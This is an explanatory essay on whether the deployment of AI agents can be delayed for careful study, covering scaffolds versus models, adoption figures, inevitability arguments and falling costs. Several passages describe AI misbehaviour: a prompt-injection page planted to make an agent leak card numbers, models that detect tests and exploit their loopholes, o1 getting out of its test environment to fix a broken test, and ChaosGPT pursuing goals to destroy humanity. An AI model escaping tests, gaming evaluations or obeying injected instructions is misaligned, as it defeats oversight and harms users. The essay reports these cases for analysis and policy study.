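# Can the deployment of AI agents be delayed for careful study once agents are cheap to build?

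## What is an AI agent, and what would be delayed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using software tools, with little human direction. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces more text. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can open files, run programs, send messages and spend money before it reports back. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues similarly distinguish conversing with a chatbot from delegating multi-step tasks to an agent.

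Computer scientists have for decades called nearly any AI system an "agent," as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, points out in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*: "It's just that some of them are very simple." The debate over delay concerns a newer, narrower kind of agent. Some researchers want developers to hold these agents back until someone has studied them carefully, because an agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. Others answer that nobody can hold them back, since agents cost little to build once a capable model exists. Who is right depends a good deal on which part of an agent would be delayed.

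### How a model becomes an agent

Scientific American uses the example of planning a summer holiday. Suppose a user types a request for a week in Lisbon in July, with a window seat, a hotel with a pool, and a budget of $1,500. A program sends this text to the model, along with a list of available tools (flight search, hotel search, a payment form) and instructions for requesting each one. The model first writes a short plan in ordinary sentences, then a request in a fixed format to search for flights on certain dates.

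The model only produces text, so it cannot search for anything itself. The surrounding program picks out the request, queries the flight site, appends the results to everything written so far and sends it all back to the model. The model's second output might be a request to book the cheapest flight. If the airline's site returns a notice that the flight is full, the program adds the notice to the text, and the third output is probably a search on another airline. No programmer had to write a rule for full flights. This loop repeats until the model produces a final message with no request in it, or until the program reaches a preset limit on steps or spending.

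The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that turns it into an agent by feeding its output back to it in a loop and connecting it to tools. A competent programmer can write a basic scaffold in an afternoon, and hobbyists were already running such loops in 2023 with AutoGPT, a free scaffold for OpenAI's models. The model is much harder to build, because a company has to set its parameters, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, by training it on enormous quantities of text with thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models of their time. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

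The division is less clean in commercial products than in the holiday example. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both first made for programming, have elaborate scaffolds, and their developers train the models to work well inside them. But the division still matters for delay. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, helps to show why by separating three properties of an agent. Autonomy is how much the agent does without further instruction, which depends on how someone has configured the system. Action space is the set of things it can do in the world, which depends on its tools. Goal complexity is how large and long a task it can manage, which depends on the model and on how much earlier work the system can keep track of.

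Whether the holiday agent asks the user before paying is a setting, and whether it can pay depends on whether anyone has connected a payment tool. How it copes with the full flight depends mostly on the model. Anyone with access to a capable model can change the setting or connect the tool in minutes, so a developer who withholds only its own scaffold delays rather little. Withholding the model has more effect because outsiders cannot easily supply one.

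### Five things that could wait

"Delaying agents" can mean at least five different things, and different people control them.

| What waits | What it consists of | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The long computation that produces a new model | The frontier developer, within whatever the law allows |
| Internal use | A developer's use of its own model before any outsider has access | The developer alone |
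| Limited release | Access for a chosen group of users, under conditions | The developer picks the group and the terms |
| General release | Access for anyone who signs up or pays | The developer |
| Publication | Putting a scaffold's code or a model's parameters online for download | For a scaffold, whoever wrote it; for parameters, usually the company that trained the model |

Internal use is the easiest of these to forget because nobody outside the company sees it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now produces more than 85% of their AI output through Codex, and that its researchers have increased their use even faster. Those figures do not separate released models from unreleased ones, but they give an idea of how much agent work can go on inside a developer. A company could postpone a new model's general release by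 six months and still have agents running on it internally the whole time, writing code, running experiments and handling documents. The company's own systems would then be exposed to whatever risks the model carries from the first day.

Developers can usually reverse a general release. When a developer sells access over the internet, the model stays on computers under the developer's control, and customers' software sends requests to it. The developer can cut off a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. No one can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Meta's Llama models are an early example. Any study that might change a company's decision to release such a model has to come before publication.

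Control over scaffolds and tools is spread among thousands of programmers, who don't wait for the frontier developers. On 5 December 2024, somebody put an unofficial connector for Google Calendar on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By Stein's account, Anthropic built a calendar tool into its Claude chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Anyone willing to install a small program could therefore use a calendar tool about four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did.

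Even after agents are generally released, the organisations that use them decide when to let them act without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The drop is large for a single month and may partly reflect who responded. Even so, a sizeable share of these organisations have agents and are choosing to have a person review the changes they make.

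### What careful study would consist of

Before giving outsiders access, a developer can run an agent in an artificial copy of the setting where it will work. For the holiday agent, this means a fake airline site, a fake bank account and traps, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's card number to a stranger (an attack called prompt injection). Testers run the task hundreds of times and count how often the agent sends the number. They can also look for faults that involve no attacker, such as an agent that books a non-refundable room in the wrong month and reports success.

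Tests like these have already altered releases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The report also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Running a test for more weeks may therefore reveal little if the model recognises it as a test.

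Trials with chosen users avoid some of these problems. The airlines and the money are real, few people are exposed, and the developer can keep detailed logs and stop the trial. Users also try things that no tester thought of. But a trial of a few hundred people can't reproduce the effects of scale, such as what happens when a great many agents use the same booking site in the same minute.

Fixing a fault takes time as well as knowledge. The developer may have to retrain the model, block some types of request, or require human approval before any payment. A bank or airline whose website was built for human customers may also need months to prepare for agents that click faster than people do, and it can hardly start until it knows what to expect.

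A delay helps with all this only if somebody has decided what to test and which results would end it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments remain voluntary.

### Agents in use at the end of 2026

Nobody can now delay the arrival of AI agents in general, because people already use them. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that people outside the software industry began letting agents manage their calendars, files and web browsers at the start of 2026. In July, OpenAI said its two agent products, Codex and the more general ChatGPT Work, had passed 10 million weekly users, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that this is not a count of paying customers. By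 the end of September the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's developer conference. That is still only about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Most of these researchers work for OpenAI or were under contract to it, and Axios reports that a model estimated the task lengths from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data. The tenfold figure is best read as evidence that the share is rising, not as a precise measure of the increase.

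Adoption by businesses is more uneven. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Even these figures may overstate adoption at the typical firm. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, reports that only 17% to 20% of American businesses were using AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

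Agents have gone furthest in programming, where the evidence doesn't rest on survey answers. Coding agents can turn a description of a task into a complete "pull request", a proposed change to a shared body of code (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Agentic Much?*, 2026). Many leave a signature on the request. On 1 December 2026 the data firm Amplifying (2026) found such signatures on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub. The true share made by agents is presumably higher, since their work can also be posted unsigned.

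The best evidence on what agents can do to the world around them comes from Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools. The study covers tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, released in November 2024. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers and post them publicly. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and a registry named Smithery, then removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools, which left 19,388. A language model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

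Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Action tools make up only 36% of the tools on offer, so their high share of downloads reflects what people choose to install. Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to police than a tool with a single function, because the same browser tool can fetch a timetable or download malware.

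The download figures have weaknesses. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. A download may reflect only a brief experiment, and the method counts each one as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular server with many action tools can raise action tools' share a lot. The figures also omit private tools inside companies. The move from reading to acting is probably real, since it also appears among the commercial servers, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how much of agents' behaviour changes things.

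Most of this activity is still fairly mundane. Servers for software and other IT work account for 90% of downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes jobs such as administering computer systems. Tools for making payments are an exception, and the number of public servers offering them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Agents are also helping to build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers at the start of 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. This makes it even harder to slow agents down by holding back the software around the model.

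Today's agents are already on general release, so a delay could now apply only to more capable ones, which would work for longer with fewer checks. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that take on continuing responsibilities as well as single tasks. According to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing describes a future of millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last for weeks, and warns investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace.

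## Why do some people think agents will be built whatever anyone decides?

The belief that nobody can hold agents back is older than working agents. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a "tool" instead of becoming an agent. His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

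Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the result to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the action, so people could have powerful AI and still approve every step. But by these definitions, tools and agents differ very little. Anyone who can read a tool's recommendation can usually write a program to carry it out, and a modern scaffold is such a program.

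### Why tools might not stay tools

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) accepted that a system that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts, but argued that somebody would soon build an agent anyway because its owner would get more out of it. They made this argument in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of existing ideas for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

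People who hold this view cite fields where speed matters. Trading firms already let algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. Some missile-defence systems gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Once one side in a market or a war stops requiring human approval, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy add odder motives. A dying person, or a government losing a war, might release a dangerous system on the small chance that it would save them, and some designers might prefer advanced minds to be free.

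Gwern puts the economic argument in mathematical terms using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If human review takes a share *h* of the time a job needs, even infinitely fast software can speed up the job by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the software and one for the human check. Infinitely fast software would only cut the total to one second, while a rival without the check has no such limit. As the software gets faster, the human check takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so a firm gains more by removing it.

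A human working with an AI may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with computer assistance. Strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess suits this argument, though, because its rules are fixed and winning is exactly defined. The goal is less clear when someone plans a holiday, because people often find out what they want only when they see the options.

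Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside software to use will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also always match a tool by not acting when action is unhelpful. This seems right, but many of the "actions" on Gwern's list are choices inside the training process, and a model that picks its own practice examples doesn't thereby gain the ability to act in the outside world, such as by withdrawing money from someone's bank account.

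Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, described a stranger route in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a planning tool for the most effective way to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself. The best plan for almost any goal may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A reader objected that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered a similar challenge by saying that he could easily set up a toy case, and that the real question was how far it generalised. Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This second concern turned out to be the better forecast, because programmers have openly connected language models to calendars, browsers and payments without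 a model having to trick them into it.

Developers might also create agents without intending to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. o1 was persisting at a single task, which falls short of having long-range goals. The supplement's other reason, which needs less interpretation, is that companies make agents on purpose because users want them and investors are excited about them.

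Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that published Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he argued that people can't just decide not to build it, since the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He allowed that human science might solve the safety problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thought nobody would get them. In a passage that the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he guesses that at best only a few actors will have AGI for a period of three months to two years. During that time they could choose not to push it to a dangerous level. After that too many others would have it, so somebody would need to use the interval to protect the world from them.

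Yudkowsky was writing about systems that could end human life, which a holiday-booking agent can't do. People who apply the same reasoning to ordinary agents need to show that it still holds when the stakes are lower and there are far more builders.

### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks hobbyists had turned it into agents. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the two best-known programs in *On AutoGPT*. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, made AutoGPT, which soon became the most popular project on GitHub. A venture capitalist who did not code came up with a similar program, BabyAGI, and had GPT-4 write it. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, estimated the work at about three days.

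Both programs had GPT-4 split a goal into tasks, put them in order, work through them and revise the list as results came in. They stored a record of its work outside the model. AutoGPT could also browse the web through plug-ins.

About a month after GPT-4's release, somebody gave ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT, goals that included "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance," and "attain immortality." According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), it compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets to try to influence people. A commenter on Herd's post who watched the video of it at work thought it meandered around its objective without making progress.

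The harmless agents weren't much better. Mowshowitz asked what AutoGPT had accomplished so far and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", but acknowledged that some people had found it useful for market research. AutoGPT strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left things half-finished. Another of Herd's readers had spent a few days with both programs and could not get them to write a batch of blog posts from a list without going off task. This reader concluded that the user's constant corrections in ordinary chats had mattered more than they seemed to.

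Herd still found the episode frightening. "Anyone can spawn a dumb AGI," he wrote, and each new model would make it less dumb. He expected an internet full of such programs within a year. Since he also thought attack was easier than defence, he concluded that the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. He did see a large advantage in the agents taking their goals and planning in English, because people could read what they were doing.

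Mowshowitz argued that people had shown they would turn any model into an agent if they could, and that there was "no way to stop that". He concluded that it was better to do so immediately, with weak models, than to let an agent overhang grow (a gap between what existing models could do as agents and what anyone has yet built with them). *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers the same conclusion, on the grounds that people will make agents anyway.

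Both were right that people would be motivated to build agents. When a capable model is on sale, somebody will run it in a loop as an agent within weeks, and somebody else will give an agent a murderous goal to see what happens. They had less reason to be confident about the pace, and the internet full of agents that Herd predicted took much longer than a year. Axios dates the spread of agents beyond the software industry to the start of 2026, almost three years after AutoGPT. Better scaffolds explain some of the progress in between. But the main complaint in 2023 was that the model lost track of its task, and hobbyists could do little about that until frontier developers had trained better models. Mowshowitz had predicted that these systems would stay severely limited at first and improve greatly with the next generation of models.

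### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the reasoning out formally, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. Agents are more useful than tools, so people will want them.
2. Many parties are able to build them.
3. One builder is enough to create the danger that careful study was supposed to prevent.
4. Nobody can stop every party that is able to build them.

According to the inevitability argument, someone will therefore build agents once they are feasible, whatever any one party decides, and studying them carefully first is not an option.

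The conclusion about study also assumes that others will catch up before the study can be done. If all four claims are true but the second builder is a year behind the first, the first has a year to study its agent before anyone else has one. Yudkowsky's interval of three months to two years seems hopelessly short to him because he wants a solution to the whole problem of controlling superhuman AI. A company that only wants to know how often its booking agent falls for a fake airline site could learn a lot in three months.

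### Do people need a full agent?

The claim that agents are useful is the best supported of the four, since tens of millions of people now use them every week. How much autonomy people need agents to have is less clear. Karnofsky and Gwern write as if there were two kinds of system, one that advises and one that acts. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, use more than two categories. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they sort systems by how much of the program's behaviour the model decides.

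| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

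Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last level. They collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how each would change as the model took over more decisions. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks, but privacy, security and safety get steadily worse. At the lower levels, a developer controls the code an agent can run and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can open a breach that no developer foresaw.

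Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people averted war by checking one warning system against another. The researchers conclude from such cases, and from their list of values, that full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify the harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and harms.

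This is a serious reply to the claim about usefulness. If an agent that asks before paying provides nine-tenths of the value, the pressure to build one that never asks is much weaker than Gwern's comparison of agents with tools implies. But the analysis sorts risks by reasoning and example and doesn't measure how often things go wrong, so it doesn't show at what point the risks of more autonomy outweigh the benefits.

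The line is also hard to maintain in practice. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code routinely write and run new code, which puts them on the bottom row of the table. Mitchell and colleagues' written definition is narrower, covering only systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to a test environment might not count as fully autonomous. The classification then depends on how well the environment confines the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which proposes its own scale, cites Mitchell and colleagues' call to stop and notes that the work continues regardless. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell says the field most needs new ideas for guardrails, because security and privacy protections have not advanced along with the agents.

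Nate Sharpe, a blogger who had just taken a twelve-week course on AI safety, draws the line differently in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He repeats Anthony Aguirre's suggestion that developers build AI with at most two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is intelligent and autonomous but can only drive. Sharpe's example of a system that is intelligent and general but not autonomous is a large language model such as Claude or GPT-4. But a scaffold can make such a model autonomous. The rule could still restrain a company that sells access to a model, but once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can decide whether to add a scaffold.

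### How many builders are there?

Richards built only AutoGPT's scaffold, though the project seemed to prove that anyone could build an agent. The model that did the planning belonged to OpenAI and ran on computers it controlled. One of Herd's readers noted that if an AutoGPT-style agent broke into a computer cluster, OpenAI could stop it by cutting off its access to the model. An agent built on an open-weight model could not be stopped this way.

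Many parties can build scaffolds, or agents that run on models that are already open, but far fewer can build agents at the frontier. The more builders there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. Suppose each party that could build a certain agent has a 90% chance of holding back, and that they decide independently. With five parties, the chance that all of them hold back is 59%. With fifty, it is about half of one percent. There are fewer than ten frontier developers, while AutoGPT had thousands of imitators, so one can believe that restraint is hopeless for scaffolds but possible for the most capable models.

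Real developers don't decide independently, either. They watch one another and are subject to the same laws. This can make delay less likely, if one company's launch prompts the others to follow, or much more likely, if a single rule binds all five.

### Is one builder enough?

A single builder is enough to create some dangers. If an agent could design and release a pandemic virus, other builders' caution would hardly matter. But the harm from most of what agents now get wrong depends on how many people use them. Booking a hotel in the wrong month, for example, is a nuisance when one person's agent does it and a problem for the hotel industry when ten million agents do.

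Even a dangerous agent would face defences. Slate Star Codex's book review of the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future full of highly capable AI services, each of which handles one kind of problem and has no goals beyond it. Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving general-purpose agent anyway, but he thinks the services could help keep the world safe from it. If attack is easier than defence, as Herd believes, that protection is less likely to work. The disagreement is about security, and the answer is probably different for computer networks, which people can repair overnight, than for human bodies.

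Someone can also build an agent without it being widely deployed. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Independent programmers were not so cautious, and Stein recorded a surge in public payment tools. But a tool inside ChatGPT reaches a billion users who don't have to look for it, as they would on GitHub. Three years after AutoGPT, most American businesses still weren't using AI, according to Census Bureau figures.

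In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of slowing AI development. In Karpf's view, new technologies go where the money is, and regulation helps decide where that is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. His position is strong because wide deployment needs companies with customers, bank accounts and a legal address, and governments know how to influence such companies.

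Karpf can therefore accept nearly everything Gwern says about profit and still reject the conclusion. Removing the human check is profitable only if somebody else pays for the mistakes. If a bank had to refund every payment its agent made in error, saving a second on each transaction might not be worth it. Karpf doubts that companies will impose such costs on themselves. He points out that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it, and that without this requirement the industry tends to capture its own monitors. His piece is a short opinion article that argues from analogy, and he is more concerned with who should regulate than with whether regulation can keep up. His argument applies to most of the ways an agent could come to handle millions of people's money, but not to an anonymous programmer with a downloaded model.

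### Could anyone stop them all?

Nobody can stop every hobbyist from writing a loop. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that AGI would be similarly easy to hide, since it needs far less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon. They also noted that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even modest surveillance might detect. Some of the evidence they cite comes from Gwern, the writer best known for saying that tools will become agents. Gwern had argued that progress in computing depends on a few very expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate.

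Most of the people who made the inevitability argument still left room for regulation or a pause. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected proposals to give up the technology for good, but they supported regulation because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. Gwern concedes that law and the fear of disaster "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", and says only that the pressure will always be there. Yudkowsky, as Sharpe notes, wants all frontier AI development to pause. He argued in 2022 that a few careful developers can't save the situation by abstaining, which is compatible with thinking that governments could. *AGI isn't just a technology* goes further and calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI, but it relies on Gwern's argument about incentives, which doesn't rule out a collective decision.

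Sharpe argues that AGI is not inevitable. He defines AGI as a system that matches the smartest humans in nearly every field, acts on its own for more than a month, runs at least five times faster than a person, and is cheap and easy to copy. He agrees that competition, money, military rivalry and a cultural faith in progress all push towards it, but says countries have held back from dangerous technologies before. He answers the objection that someone will cheat by arguing that arms control has partly worked despite cheating, and that people who assume coordination is impossible help to make it so. He answers the objection that China will build AGI if America doesn't by arguing that an AGI nobody can control is a catastrophe whoever owns it.

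He concedes that training runs would be harder to verify than missile silos, and that the economic rewards of AGI may be far larger than those of any technology that countries have given up. He doesn't think an immediate pause on frontier development is feasible, and would rather that governments agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger one. He leaves a large gap by treating the problem of how to keep enough actors from defecting "as an exercise for the reader". Still, to rebut the claim that agents are inevitable, he needs to show only that a collective delay is possible.

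### What one developer's restraint can achieve

Even if nobody coordinates and someone is certain to build an agent, a developer's decision to wait usually has some effect, though less than the developer would like. A developer in this position might still conclude that waiting is pointless.

Suppose a developer could release a new agent today and its nearest rival will be ready in *g* months. If the developer waits *d* months, the world gets the agent after *d* months or *g* months, whichever is shorter. With a lead of four months, waiting three months delays the agent by three months, and waiting a year delays it by four. Waiting therefore delays the agent unless the developer has no lead. Developers had no lead on scaffolds in 2023, when somebody else would have written AutoGPT the same week if its developer had declined to.

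Once the rival has released its agent, further waiting protects only the careful developer's own customers, and may send some of them to a company that tests less. But what the developer learned while waiting remains useful. If it finds in the second month that a certain kind of web page makes the agent give away card numbers, it can tell the rival, the banks and the browser makers before the rival launches.

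The rival's date isn't fixed either. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the economist James Miller's worry that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, reasoning that somebody else might otherwise take them first. In such a race, one company's haste makes the others hurry, so its decision to wait could lengthen *g* as well as *d*. But waiting could also encourage a rival to speed up if it sees a chance to get ahead.

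## How cheap is an agent, and how long can a careful developer hold back?

How long a careful developer can hold an agent back depends on how soon someone else can offer the same thing, which depends partly on cost. Calling an agent cheap may refer to the cost of writing the scaffold, running the model or training it. Scaffolds cost almost nothing to write and the cost of running a model has fallen sharply, but training a frontier model costs more than ever.

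### What each part costs

The best public figures for running an agent on a long task come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute had agents attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each agent could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

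At advertised prices, one such run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model got the least far into the network, behind even an Anthropic model that was seven months older and not Anthropic's best. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. The fairest price comparison comes from shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. Those cost $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

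At $85 for 100 million tokens, having a coding agent write and debug a basic scaffold would cost about 85 cents if it used a million tokens. Scaffolds were already inexpensive in 2023, when BabyAGI took about three days to make. Polished ones such as Codex need teams of engineers, but developers can start with a simpler one.

Some agent work is still fairly expensive. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and built working attacks from them for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal could easily afford that, though it is too much for a prank. If agents run on cheap models, there could be nearly 2 billion of them in the near future, according to an upper estimate reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

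Training, by contrast, has become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 23 times what it spent in all of 2023. This total includes computing used to serve customers, so it is far more than the cost of training one model.

The price of a training run has to be estimated from the number of calculations it took. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and labels the figure speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $3 an hour, GPT-5's run would cost nearly $140 million and Kimi K2.5's about $12 million. Yet the two models score almost the same, 150 and 148, on Epoch's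 Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

So it can be much cheaper to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Still, a developer with only $12 million could not expect to produce a model like Kimi K2.5, because the final training run comes after a long series of experiments, many of which fail. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

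### How quickly running costs fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the past three years.

If a result costs *C* today and the trend holds, it will cost *C*/13ᵗ after *t* years. The cost halves when 13ᵗ = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 0.27 years, or about 99 days. It falls by about a quarter in six weeks (0.115 years) and tenfold in about 11 months. The $85 run would cost about $63 after six weeks, $8.50 after 11 months and 50 cents after two years.

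New capabilities get cheaper even faster. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score at first falls 75-fold a year, halving about every two months. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Their best example fits the early rate. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. The early fall may be so fast partly because companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive, in which case some of it is a shrinking profit margin.

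Other estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year, and the earlier estimates it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. One of Roodman and Bye's readers pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the decline. Another argued that finished agent work also involves retries, checks and a person's approval, and that the total price probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold. This second objection matters more for agents, because answering a multiple-choice science question requires none of those steps.

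Better hardware explains only a small part of the trend. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. The rest has to come from sources such as smaller models that do the same work, more efficient software and thinner margins.

The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model, not the cost of training one. Falling running costs don't by themselves help a rival match a model that its developer has withheld, because the rival doesn't have that model to run. Once a rival has an equally good model, however, the capability spreads quickly, because within a year or so nearly anyone who wants it can afford to run it.

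### How soon others catch up

Catch-up time is the time between one developer reaching a capability and others being able to offer or download it. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through their developers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by looking back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

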